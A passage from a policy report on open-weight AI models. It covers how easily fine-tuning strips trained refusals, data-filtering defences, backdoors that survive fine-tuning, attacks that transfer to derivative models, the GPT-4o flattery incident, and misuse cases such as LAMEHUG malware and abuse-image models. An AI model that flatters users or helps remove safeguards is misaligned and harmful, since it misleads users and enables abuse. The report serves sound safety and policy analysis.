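| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | A server with eight such chips |
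| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | A server with eight of the newest chips |

The model also needs working memory, which grows with the length of each conversation and the number of people using it at once. The published files for Kimi K3 total 1.56 terabytes because Moonshot stored some of the weights at higher precision.

Few individuals own a machine like the one in the bottom row. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a popular program for running models, recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and warns that the model barely fits. Running it on the slightly older B200 takes at least 16 chips. Yotta Labs' *Kimi K3 Hardware Requirements* (2026) reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for a service with many customers. Owners of such equipment are mostly cloud companies, AI developers, large firms, governments and some universities.

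People with less money can compress the model further. Unsloth offers a 594-gigabyte version called "1-bit" (*Kimi K3*), though its size works out to an average of about 1.7 bits per weight. Unsloth says this version needs at least 610 gigabytes of memory, and ran it on four B200s at 36 tokens a second, slightly faster than the 32.9 listed for Moonshot's own service in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). The Hugging Face user qtum ran two even smaller versions (*Kimi-K3-GGUF*) on a server with eight H100s, a chip that Nvidia announced in 2022. The smallest leaves out 64 of the model's 896 "experts", the blocks of weights that it switches between.

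The compression reduces quality. Unsloth reports a "top-1 accuracy" of about 78.9 per cent for its version, which presumably means that its first choice for the next token matches the full model's about four times in five. The differences could matter little in a letter but a lot in a long piece of code, where one wrong token can break everything after it.

Dividing a model into experts also lets people run it on cheaper machines. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for any one token, so a computer can keep most of the weights in ordinary memory, which is slower but much cheaper than graphics memory. Unsloth's *Kimi K2.5 GGUF* says that a PC with 16 gigabytes of graphics memory and 256 gigabytes of ordinary memory can run a compressed version of Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion weights, at five tokens a second or more. An enthusiast could own such a PC. Five tokens a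 second is roughly reading speed, which is fine for questions and answers, but an agent that writes 50,000 tokens for a task would take nearly three hours.

### Renting a machine or using someone else's copy

People can run the model without owning the hardware. The marketplace Vast.ai rents out other people's chips by use, and its guide *Kimi K3* advertises ready-made set-ups for the model. Someone who rents a machine has a complete copy of the weights and decides which filters to install, if any. The company renting out the machine may know who is paying but not what they ask the model.

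An even easier option is to send requests to a copy that another company runs. *Kimi K3 Open Weights Are Out*, by LLM Gateway, which resells such access, points out that being able to download a model is not the same as being able to run it, and lists ways to use K3 without a graphics chip. iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here* notes that even Ollama, whose purpose is running models locally, offered K3 through the cloud when the weights came out.

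Hosted access is cheap in small amounts. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output, so 10,000 personalised letters, each with 500 tokens of instructions and 300 of text, would cost about $60, plus the charge for any reasoning the model does first. But a host can read requests, install filters and close accounts, whether or not the law requires it, so hosted access restores the known operator that a deployment rule needs. The user may still be able to choose a host in another country with weaker checks.

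Open Ollama servers provide a third kind of access. SentinelLABS warns that criminals can use them for free while the owners pay for the electricity. But given the sizes Censys found, hardly any of these servers could run a model like K3.

### Are the largest models only a risk in well-resourced hands?

In their framework, Tse and colleagues, from the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power and skill. They infer this from those requirements, without a count of actual misusers.

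The inference that users must be well-resourced is strongest for people who want the full model at full speed, unmonitored. They need a large server and someone who can operate it. A state agency or an organised criminal group can manage that, but so can a moderately skilled person who rents the server for a day, which already stretches the meaning of "well-resourced". People who accept a host that might notice them need only a few dollars. A compressed copy on a slow machine may be enough for a misuser who needs only a few good answers.

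Smaller models also weaken the claim, because a misuser only needs a model that is good enough for the task. *JFinBench* (2026), a test built from Japanese financial certification exams, compared nine open-weight models and found that scores rose with size, with a correlation of 0.82, which leaves about a third of the variation unexplained by size. A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with about half a trillion weights beat three models with a trillion or more. This shows that the hardware needed for a given score can fall, but a model of that size is still far too large for a gaming PC, and a finance exam may not be a good guide to dangerous tasks.

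Cost should offer the most protection against malicious fine-tuning. A common method of retraining every weight needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or about 45 terabytes for Kimi K3. Cheaper methods leave the original weights fixed and train a small add-on, but the full model still has to fit in the machine's memory. However, only one person or group has to pay for the fine-tuning. As Tse and colleagues themselves say, whoever makes a malicious version can pass it on to many users, who then need only enough hardware to run it.

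## Which safeguards and which flaws survive copying?

Copying a model's weights does not copy system-level safeguards, such as filters and account bans. These are most of the protections a company relies on for a closed model.

### Protections that need an operator

A company that sells access to a closed model can filter requests and answers, watch for patterns of abuse, ask customers who they are and ban the ones who break its rules. If it finds a fault, it can patch the model or withdraw it. These safeguards depend on every request passing through the company's servers, so none of them apply to a copy running on someone else's servers.

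Tse and colleagues encountered this problem when they adapted an earlier risk framework to open-weight models, because the framework assumed that developers control deployment. For models of intermediate risk, it relied on identity checks, limits on the service's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where the model runs. Developers lose all three once the weights are public. Labels on AI-generated content have the same weakness, since anyone running the weights can skip the watermarking that a company can apply to everything its service produces.

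Legitimate operators may skip the filters too. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Kimi K3 on two services two weeks after Moonshot published the model's weights. Moonshot's own service had a filter, but the other company's ran the official weights without one. Developers can publish a filter alongside the weights, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends this to protect against accidents and misuse by unsophisticated users, even though anyone can switch the filter off.

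To roll back a faulty GPT-4o update in April 2025, OpenAI needed to use several of an operator's powers within a few days. It finished rolling out the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had shown that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, feeding their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. Late that night, staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the tests before launch had missed the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery.

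OpenAI would have fewer options with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model that Casper and colleagues contrast with GPT-4o. If that model had the same fault, OpenAI would not see most of the conversations that revealed it. It could publish a corrected version and take down the old files. The UK AI Security Institute notes that stopping downloads slows a model's spread, and that a safer replacement can make the old version obsolete sooner. But every existing copy would keep the fault until its operator replaced it.

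### Why trained refusals come off so easily

Refusals are copied along with a model's weights, but people can easily remove them because of how models learn them. A model gets nearly all of its knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage of training on trillions of tokens of text. A much shorter round of training then teaches it to decline certain requests. This second round changes when the model uses its knowledge but leaves most of that knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues (2023), who described such changes as a thin "wrapper" over the model's abilities. A little more training or direct edits to the weights can remove the wrapper.

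*SafeTune* (2026), which presents a software library for repairing this kind of damage, summarises research that locates refusals in a small part of the weights' structure. Other researchers have found that this part cannot be cleanly separated from the model's abilities. If they are right, removing refusals should sometimes make a model worse at other things.

Removing a model's safety behaviour costs little. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) cites one experiment in which less than $200 of work on a single graphics card cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter open model to about 1 per cent. In another, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples for a few dollars removed the safety behaviour of a commercial model hosted by its developer. A closed model is therefore also vulnerable if its operator sells fine-tuning, although the operator can inspect the training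 data and close the customer's account.

The same article reports a test by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, which graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. The models refused outright 57 per cent of the time. Two models whose safety training had been deliberately removed complied with 89 and 100 per cent of the requests. But the intact models were not very safe either. When the testers changed only the stated reason for a request, from causing harm to doing research, compliance rose from 17 to 42 per cent. The difference between an original and a stripped copy is therefore smaller than it would be if the original refused every harmful request.

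A model's large size gives its safeguards some protection against removal, though it is hard to say how much. The Combating Terrorism Center article describes removal from the largest models as uncertain and often damaging to performance, but it also notes a demonstration on Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights. When Kimi K3's weights came out in July 2026, it was not publicly known whether anyone could do the same to that model. Kimi K3 had little protection to remove against developing exploits, which are programs that attack a software flaw. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers the version that Moonshot hosted, and the Center's article reports that the safeguards on that version did not stop the model from trying to develop exploits.

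Most people who want a stripped model don't have to make one. In a talk in late 2025, Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, said that a search of Hugging Face for two common labels brought up some 7,000 models that users had altered to remove their safeguards. That count relies on uploaders describing their models honestly, and it doesn't tell us how many people use them. (The next section deals with the harm that altered models have done.)

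#### Harmless fine-tuning can do it too

The clinic's software firm may have weakened the model's refusals without meaning to. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier studies in which fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples severely damaged a model's safety. Tools that screen training data for harmful content don't flag such examples. A likely explanation for the damage is that ordinary fine-tuning data consists of requests followed by helpful answers, so the model is repeatedly trained to comply without seeing any examples of refusal.

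The effect of fine-tuning on safety varies among medical models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical derivatives with general models and found no significant overall safety benefit from the medical training. UltraMedical became consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe. For MedGemma, the result depended on the model's size. A firm like the clinic's supplier could not have known in advance whether its own model would become more or less safe, so it would have to test again after fine-tuning.

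### Can developers build protections that last?

Researchers have tried, with poor results, to make a finished model's refusals, or its ignorance of a dangerous subject, harder to remove. One such method, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material. Casper and colleagues note that developers of these defences often report resistance to hostile fine-tuning on thousands of examples. They also note that when other researchers attack the same defences, the best last for several hundred training steps and many fail within dozens. Models trained with the longer-lasting methods tend to lose some general knowledge and fluency.

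#### Leaving the knowledge out

The other approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data before the model learns it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They used a language model to list key terms from about 24,000 documents on biology that could also help someone make a weapon. They then flagged every training document that contained two or more of the terms, a little over 8 per cent of the main training set. The strictest version of the filter removed all the flagged documents. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the data for the last stage of training, and those it judged harmless were kept. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

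The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about the removed subject, they scored no better than chance when they judged each possible answer separately, and somewhat above chance in ordinary multiple choice. The team then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the team had removed. The protection withstood up to 10,000 steps, over ten times as many as the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles had no effect on this protection but quickly undid circuit breaking.

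Filtered models can still use information supplied in a prompt. When given the abstract of a relevant paper, they answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence or combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text. The researchers point out that someone who already has the right papers may not need much help from a model. Teaching the models false facts about the subject was no improvement on filtering alone.

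Running ten thousand fine-tuning steps is cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing this safeguard would cost under $100 for an attacker who has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune. O'Brien and colleagues expected the data to be the main obstacle. Another group had spent over $200,000 making the dataset they used for their attack, together with its tests, and that dataset was a fairly harmless stand-in for actual weapons knowledge.

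Maiwald and colleagues trained models on protein sequences instead of text, in five sizes up to 3 billion weights, and left out the proteins of viruses. This filter hurt performance on viral proteins more as the models got larger, and had almost no effect on other proteins. But an attacker can get viral sequences from public databases, and fine-tuning the largest model on the missing families restored its performance for $47 to $79 of rented computing. By the usual estimate of training compute, the fine-tuning used less than half of one percent as much as the original training.

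Developers may be able to make removed knowledge harder to restore. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering and trained a model to get worse at one subject, medicine, while it learned everything else. At a billion weights, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. This kind of protection would hinder legitimate users just as much, such as a firm that wanted to fine-tune the model for a clinic.

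#### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous somebody else could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a technically skilled attacker who had millions of dollars to spend on computing but could not train such a model from scratch. They trained the model by rewarding it for complying with harmful requests, and refusals fell to nearly zero while its scores on general benchmarks held up. They then trained it further in biology, using a web browser and specialist data, and in hacking, using 264 practice challenges.

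The biology training raised gpt-oss's scores on many tests, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. On OpenAI's own tests, the altered model scored one point better than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one measure and worse on the rest. On outside tests, the two scored about the same. The hacking training made hardly any difference. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that the altered gpt-oss did not reach that level either.

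This is good evidence, but only about one model in one month. Wallace and colleagues say they could have underestimated the danger because, among other reasons, they used small training sets and simple tools and never tried putting the filtered documents back. They compared their altered model with rival open-weight models that nobody had altered in the same way, which probably understates what was already available. They also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any one of them standing out. Later attackers can use better methods on the same files, and the published copies cannot change in response.

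#### Why filtering works for some dangers and not others

Wallace and colleagues found no clear benefit from cutting biology data. OpenAI had reduced several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, yet the model did as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability without the same cut. The size of the cut may explain why O'Brien's team got a different result. They removed every document their filter caught, whereas halving the data would still leave about five hundred documents on a fact that appeared in a thousand. The comparison with o4-mini is also loose, since the two models may have differed in other ways.

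The effect of filtering also depends on what developers try to remove. Two other groups removed toxic text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but fails on general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything, which a model can learn without specialist facts. Casper and colleagues add that removing a whole scientific field seems to work better than removing a narrow topic within it.

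Filtering training data works fairly well for biology because detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses comes from a limited specialist literature, and a model can write letters or computer code without it. Hacking depends much more on ordinary programming, and repairing security holes requires the same knowledge as exploiting them. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can separate the two. The gpt-oss experiment suggests that this would be difficult. When the altered model failed at hacking, the main causes were poor use of time, trouble with tools and stopping too early. Developers are working to fix those weaknesses for ordinary customers, so hacking ability will probably keep rising even if they delete every hacking manual from the training data.

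*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) accepts that information with both good and bad uses is hard to filter, but still considers filtering safer than relying on weak protections added later. It suggests that the developer of a closed model could offer a filtered version to the public and a full version to trusted users. A developer that publishes weights can do this only if it withholds the weights of the full version.

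### What derivatives inherit

A model's flaws are often more durable than its refusals. According to *Inherited Weights* (2026), a derivative keeps most of its base model's knowledge, its way of splitting text into tokens, and its cultural assumptions and opinions. It can also keep hidden things, such as memorised training data. Renaming the derivative changes none of this. To take an invented example, if the base model underestimates pain in some group of patients, the clinic's assistant may well do so too.

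Security weaknesses pass down in the same way. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites an experiment in which hostile prompts designed against a base model worked better on its derivatives than prompts designed against unrelated models. An attacker who wanted to manipulate the clinic's private assistant could therefore practise on any available copy of its base model.

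*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 16,977 Hugging Face models flagged as vulnerable. Only 136 of them had served as the base for other models, with 419 derivatives in total. One of these, the medical model medalpaca-7b, had 32 fine-tuned versions. Of the 3,765 flagged models that named a parent, only 57 had a parent that was also flagged. Most of the flagged vulnerabilities therefore seem not to have come from a flagged parent, although the figures leave out any parents that uploaders didn't declare.

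Backdoors are flaws that someone deliberately trains into a model, so that it misbehaves when it meets a particular trigger and acts normally the rest of the time. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), backdoors planted in a base model survived extensive fine-tuning on clean data. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), fine-tuning on an unrelated task weakened a backdoor, but the attack still succeeded about 40 per cent of the time, and the backdoor did not show in the model's accuracy on its normal work.

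Harmless fine-tuning can wear away a model's refusals but leave a backdoor in place, probably because fine-tuning mostly changes the behaviour that its examples exercise. Examples of helpful answers train the model directly against refusing. But clean data is unlikely to contain the backdoor's trigger, so nothing in the training weakens the hidden response.

When the developer fixes a flaw in the base model, each derivative has to be rebuilt to include the fix. The clinic's supplier would have to start again from the corrected base model, repeat the medical fine-tuning, test the result and send it to the clinic. Some of the thousand other operators would do the same, but others would never hear about the problem. Tse and colleagues point out that when many applications share a few base models, the same unresolved flaw can make them fail together.

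### What a test of the original is worth

Suppose an inspector tests the clinic's assistant and finds that it almost never gives dangerous answers. That result depends on the filter, the standing instructions and the trained refusals. The thousand copies may have only the refusals, and some of their operators may have removed those. To assess the copies, the inspector would need to test the model's weights without the filter or instructions, then test them again after a serious attempt to make them dangerous.

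OpenAI accepts this in its model card for gpt-oss, where it states that testing for an open release should cover the ways in which a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. Tse and colleagues recommend the same, and cite evidence that the gap in dangerous abilities between an intact model and a stripped one widens as models get larger. Few developers report such tests. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the leading open-weight releases, gpt-oss was the only one they knew of whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning before release. Outside auditors need the weights themselves to do this work, and an inspector who can only type questions into the clinic's assistant can't do it. (Whether a government should require such a review before publication is a question for a later section.)

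Bad results from the original deployment are more likely to apply to copies than good results are. If the inspector finds a bias or security hole that came from the base model, other derivatives probably have it too, and the inspector should tell the developer. A good refusal score is weak evidence about any copy that someone else has fine-tuned, for any purpose. If the inspector finds that the model lacks certain dangerous knowledge, most copies should lack it too, until someone with the right data adds it.

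## What harm has been traced to copies beyond the operator's control?

An inspector could find out what the thousand unidentified copies had done only by working backwards from the harm. Some cases have been traced to a model that anyone can download and others to a company's hosted service, but many have not been traced to any model. The evidence is strongest for sexual imagery, because investigators have found the altered models as well as the pictures.

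### Sexual imagery of children

The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) counts 8,029 AI-generated images and videos from 2025 that showed realistic child sexual abuse. The foundation is a British organisation that has legal permission to view such material and works to get it removed. Of the total, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before.

The newest figures, from October 2026, cover only still images. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). Some of them showed children under two, according to the IWF's *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found*.

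The trend is less steady than that comparison suggests. The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) puts the 2025 total 14 per cent above 2024. That implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them images, so still images seem to have fallen by about a third in 2025 while videos rose sharply. These figures count what analysts found, and a single large collection could change them a lot.

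The totals don't show which models made the images. The evidence linking the images to open models comes from what IWF analysts saw on offenders' forums. On one dark-web forum in December 2025, they found 202 custom models, including some that reproduced the faces of identified abuse victims. Offenders have trained models on photographs of one survivor, now in her twenties, and offer them as free downloads. Many such models are small add-on files that work with a published image model and run offline.

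The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) calls open-source systems the "tool of choice" for these offenders. Its analysts saw forum members warn each other against cloud services, such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because the providers might keep records that identified them. Some forums banned people who tried to use these services. Casper and colleagues also describe altered open-weight image models as the most common tool for making this material, but they cite an earlier IWF report, so the two statements are not independent.

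*AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026) reports that the IWF responded to the October figures by renewing its call for laws requiring companies to build AI tools that cannot produce such images. A removable filter on an open-weight model would not meet that demand.

### Deepfakes of adults

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted altered models instead of images. They began with Civitai, a site for sharing image models, and collected every model that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. Uploaders used the tag loosely, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

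The researchers examined more closely 15,349 variants of two open model families, Stability AI's Stable Diffusion and Black Forest Labs' Flux, from Civitai and Hugging Face. They labelled each variant by hand from its name and description. Just over 2,000 were meant to depict an identifiable person, and 96 per cent of those targeted women. The researchers then compared their findings with the two sites' terms of service.

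Uploaders' notes and online tutorials suggested that making such a model could take as little as 20 photographs, 15 minutes and a good home computer. Even so, a few people uploaded a large share of the models. One account had uploaded 975 of the "Celebrity" models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one. Uploads jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out. By December, 44 per cent of the new Flux add-ons on Civitai depicted real people.

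For ethical reasons the researchers never ran the models, so they could not say how many images people had made or how many were sexual. Only 14.5 per cent of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy" and 0.2 per cent "nude", but Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had good reason to avoid those tags. Some downloads were surely for harmless fan pictures.

Civitai's rule covered the sample pictures on a model's page but not what the model could make after download. The site was much stricter about photorealistic models of minors, and Hawkins and colleagues found none there. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned all models of real people. Two months later, the news site 404 Media found over 5,000 of the removed models on Hugging Face, where users had reuploaded them.

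Britain has gone further and passed a law against one kind of altered model. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies a program, electronic file or other "thing" made or adapted for creating child abuse images can go to prison for up to five years. Hosting companies are not liable if they did not know what a user had stored and removed it promptly once they found out. This section of the act was not yet in force in July 2026.

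This offence applies whatever the operator's size and whether or not anyone offers a service, so it covers a single file on a home computer. It probably does not cover the developer of the underlying general-purpose image model, because that developer did not make the model for abuse. (A later section covers the EU's ban on "nudification" apps.) In March 2026, the IWF knew of no equivalent federal offence in the United States, although prosecutors there can charge people who produce the images.

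### Malware that asks a model for instructions

On 10 July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, identified an email campaign against government bodies. The attachment posed as a ministry document and contained malware that CERT-UA calls LAMEHUG, according to Security Affairs' *LameHug*. CERT-UA linked the campaign, with "moderate" confidence, to APT28, a hacking group associated with Russian military intelligence.

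The LAMEHUG malware used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. According to MITRE, an American research organisation that catalogues attack methods, the malware used the model to generate one-line Windows commands and then ran them. The commands gathered system information and documents, which the malware sent to the attackers. In *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, Larsen writes that the program, which Google calls PROMPTSTEAL, was part of his Google team's first sighting of malware that queried a language model during live operations.

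There is good evidence that an open-weight model was used in a real attack. The case is weaker evidence of harm from copies beyond an operator's control, because the malware reached Qwen through Hugging Face's online service. Nobody had altered the model, and Hugging Face could have cancelled the attackers' access. The attackers could then have run the model themselves, since a compressed copy is small enough to run on a good gaming PC.

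The attackers also probably didn't need a model. CERT-UA, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), described the requests as fixed text inside the program, so the attackers could have written the finished commands there instead. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands*, IBM's security researchers thought the method might let attackers change tactics during an intrusion without sending new malware, and might make the program harder for security software to detect.

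### Criminal chatbots and what is inside them

Criminals have sold chatbots that don't refuse requests since at least 2023, when a product called WormGPT appeared on a hacking forum. The security company SlashNext reported that WormGPT was based on GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, and used it to write a persuasive fraud email. In 2025 another security company, Cato Networks, examined two later products sold under the WormGPT name. One used Mistral's open-weight Mixtral, but the other passed its customers' requests to xAI's closed model Grok. This research provides much more evidence of what the products could do than of who lost money because of them.

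Sellers have reason to exaggerate. In February 2026, Google reported that the hacking service Xanthorox depended on commercial models whose safeguards its makers had bypassed, along with some open-source software for connecting models to tools. The makers had claimed to have an independent model, and *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) cites Xanthorox as a model purpose-built for hacking that ran on private infrastructure. Given Google's findings, the case is mostly evidence about closed models rather than private copies.

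The same report, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (12 February 2026), also described malware that used Google's own closed model. A program called HONESTCUE used Gemini to write code that would download and run the next stage of an attack. In May, the group's next *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving to "industrial-scale" use of generative models. Secondary accounts of the May report say it includes the first case in which Google believes someone used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown software flaw. Those accounts don't establish whether the model was open or closed.

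### A 4chan bot and a military chatbot

GPT-J was also the base of GPT-4chan. In 2022 the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J on millions of posts from /pol/, a 4chan board notorious for hateful and extremist content. That June he let bots running the model post on the board without telling its users. By his account, they wrote about 15,000 posts in a day, over a tenth of the board's traffic. He also put the model on Hugging Face, which restricted access and then disabled downloads.

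We know who altered this model and what he did with it because he made a video about it. His bots deceived people and posted abuse on a site that already had a lot of it, and more than 300 people signed a petition condemning the project. But nobody has publicly traced an injury or an attack to the posts.

Citing research papers, Reuters reported in November 2024 that six Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built a chatbot, ChatBIT, on an early 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. They fine-tuned it to answer military questions and hoped it could help with intelligence work and operational decisions. Meta said any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised.

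ChatBIT's makers described the adaptation themselves, so the evidence that it happened is strong. There is no public evidence that the army deployed ChatBIT or that it hurt anyone. The training set contained only about 100,000 military dialogues, and Meta's head of AI research questioned how much anyone could achieve with so little. Chinese developers had also published capable models by then, so losing access to Llama would probably not have hindered the researchers much. Days after the report, Meta said it would let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama for national security work.

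### Could anyone enforce the original terms?

| Case | Terms on the original model | Who could still act |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse images and deepfakes | Early Stable Diffusion licences forbid harming minors and harassing people | Hosting sites, and police who find the maker or the files |
| LAMEHUG | A standard open-source licence with no limits on use | Hugging Face, by cancelling access |
| Chatbots built on GPT-J or Mixtral | The same standard licence | Forums that carry the adverts, and police who identify the seller |
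| GPT-4chan | The same standard licence | Hugging Face, and 4chan's moderators |
| ChatBIT | Meta's terms forbid military use | Meta in principle, though it would have to pursue a foreign army's researchers |

In three of the five rows, the developer had not forbidden the use. In the other two, the terms clearly forbade it, but people who intend to commit a serious crime, or who work for a foreign army, have little reason to fear being sued for breaching a licence. The criminal law already covered much of what the offenders and fraudsters did, but the police lacked a way to find them.

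A rule on the original developer's service would not have affected these cases, because nobody was using that service. The responses that worked, at least for a while, came from hosting sites. Hugging Face made GPT-4chan harder to get, and Civitai's ban removed thousands of deepfake models from the site where most people looked for them.

### Closed models in the incident record

The cases above leave out closed models, which were involved in some of the most serious incidents of 2025 and 2026. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. The AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded. This was a far more ambitious use of a model than LAMEHUG's one-line commands. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns,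 Google Finds* describes a North Korean group that used Gemini to profile valuable targets.

People have also used closed models to make sexual imagery on a large scale. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that people used Grok on the social network X to make about three million sexualised images over 11 days around New Year 2026, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The IWF also found criminal images on a dark-web forum whose users said they had made them with Grok, so at least some offenders use cloud services.

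xAI's control over Grok did not stop it from allowing the images in the first place. But when governments objected, the company restricted the feature within weeks, which Stability AI could not do to the copies of Stable Diffusion on people's own computers. Closed access gives the operator the power to stop a harm, and the victims still depend on the operator using it.

### Why private misuse is hard to see

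The incident record is also skewed toward models whose operators keep logs. Google and Anthropic find misuse of their models by reviewing their customers' requests. A gang that runs a model on its own machine leaves no such record with anyone. De Gregorio notes that the lack of a watermark can also make the model's output harder to trace.

LAMEHUG was easy to trace to a model because the program contained its requests and sent them to a named model on a public service. If the attackers had used a private copy of Qwen to write the malware beforehand, investigators would have found ordinary code. The IWF has the same difficulty with images. An image file sometimes records the model and software used to make it, but offenders can remove that information, and they share many models over encrypted networks that analysts cannot see.

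Victims often can't tell what made a fake image of them either, even though they know it is false. In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed somebody had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. According to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, these include images altered with ordinary editing software.

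So the public record probably understates the misuse of private copies, but that doesn't mean the unrecorded misuse is large. Closed models were usually more capable during this period, and many criminals evidently found it easier to use someone else's service than to run a model themselves.

### Did the harm need an open model?

Even a perfect trace from a harm to an open model would not show that the model was necessary, since the person might have done the same thing with another tool. The model was probably not necessary in the cases of LAMEHUG, GPT-4chan and ChatBIT. People on /pol/, for example, had been writing hateful posts for years without one. A later section discusses this comparison with other tools, called marginal risk, as a method for deciding on releases.

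The open release of the original model, and the freedom to alter it in private, very likely worsened the harm from custom models of abuse victims. Offenders wanted to train on illegal photographs, reproduce a particular child's face and leave no record with a company, and a closed service with working controls allows none of this. They could already make fakes with image-editing software, but each one took time and some skill, whereas anyone who has a custom model's file can make as many as they like.

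Deepfakes of adult women are only partly attributable to copies beyond the operator's control. Grok, a closed service, produced them in enormous numbers when its operator allowed it. When operators block them, a downloaded model is the obvious alternative.

### Dangers seen only in tests

Test results should be kept separate from evidence of actual harm. De Gregorio opens his case about hacking with a MITRE evaluation in which DeepSeek-R1 scored over 90 per cent on a test of knowledge useful for cyberattacks. The test was multiple choice, and he acknowledges the limits of that format. A high score shows that the model can answer many questions about attacks correctly, but not that anyone has used it to carry one out, or that a person with the model would succeed where the same person with a search engine would fail.

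The same caution applies to much of the evidence in the previous section, including the stripped models that complied with nearly every terrorism request and the biology scores of OpenAI's altered gpt-oss. This evidence is reason to worry about what copies could do, and a regulator who waited for victims before taking it seriously would be too late to prevent severe and sudden harms. But none of the traced cases involves a biological weapon or a disabled power grid. The people demonstrably hurt by altered open models are mostly women and girls, harmed through image models small enough to run on a home computer.

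## How long does one company's restriction keep a capability out of other hands?

New capabilities tend to appear first in closed models, whose developers can filter requests and choose their customers. These controls contain a capability only until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model, which can happen without anyone stealing or copying the first one. Researchers call this delay between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in an open-weight one the capability lag. The most careful measurements of it concern hacking.

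### Turning test scores into months

Testers measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models by finding the earliest closed model that did about as well on the same tasks and comparing the two release dates. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, roughly matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 465* that Opus 4.6 came out 4.3 months earlier.

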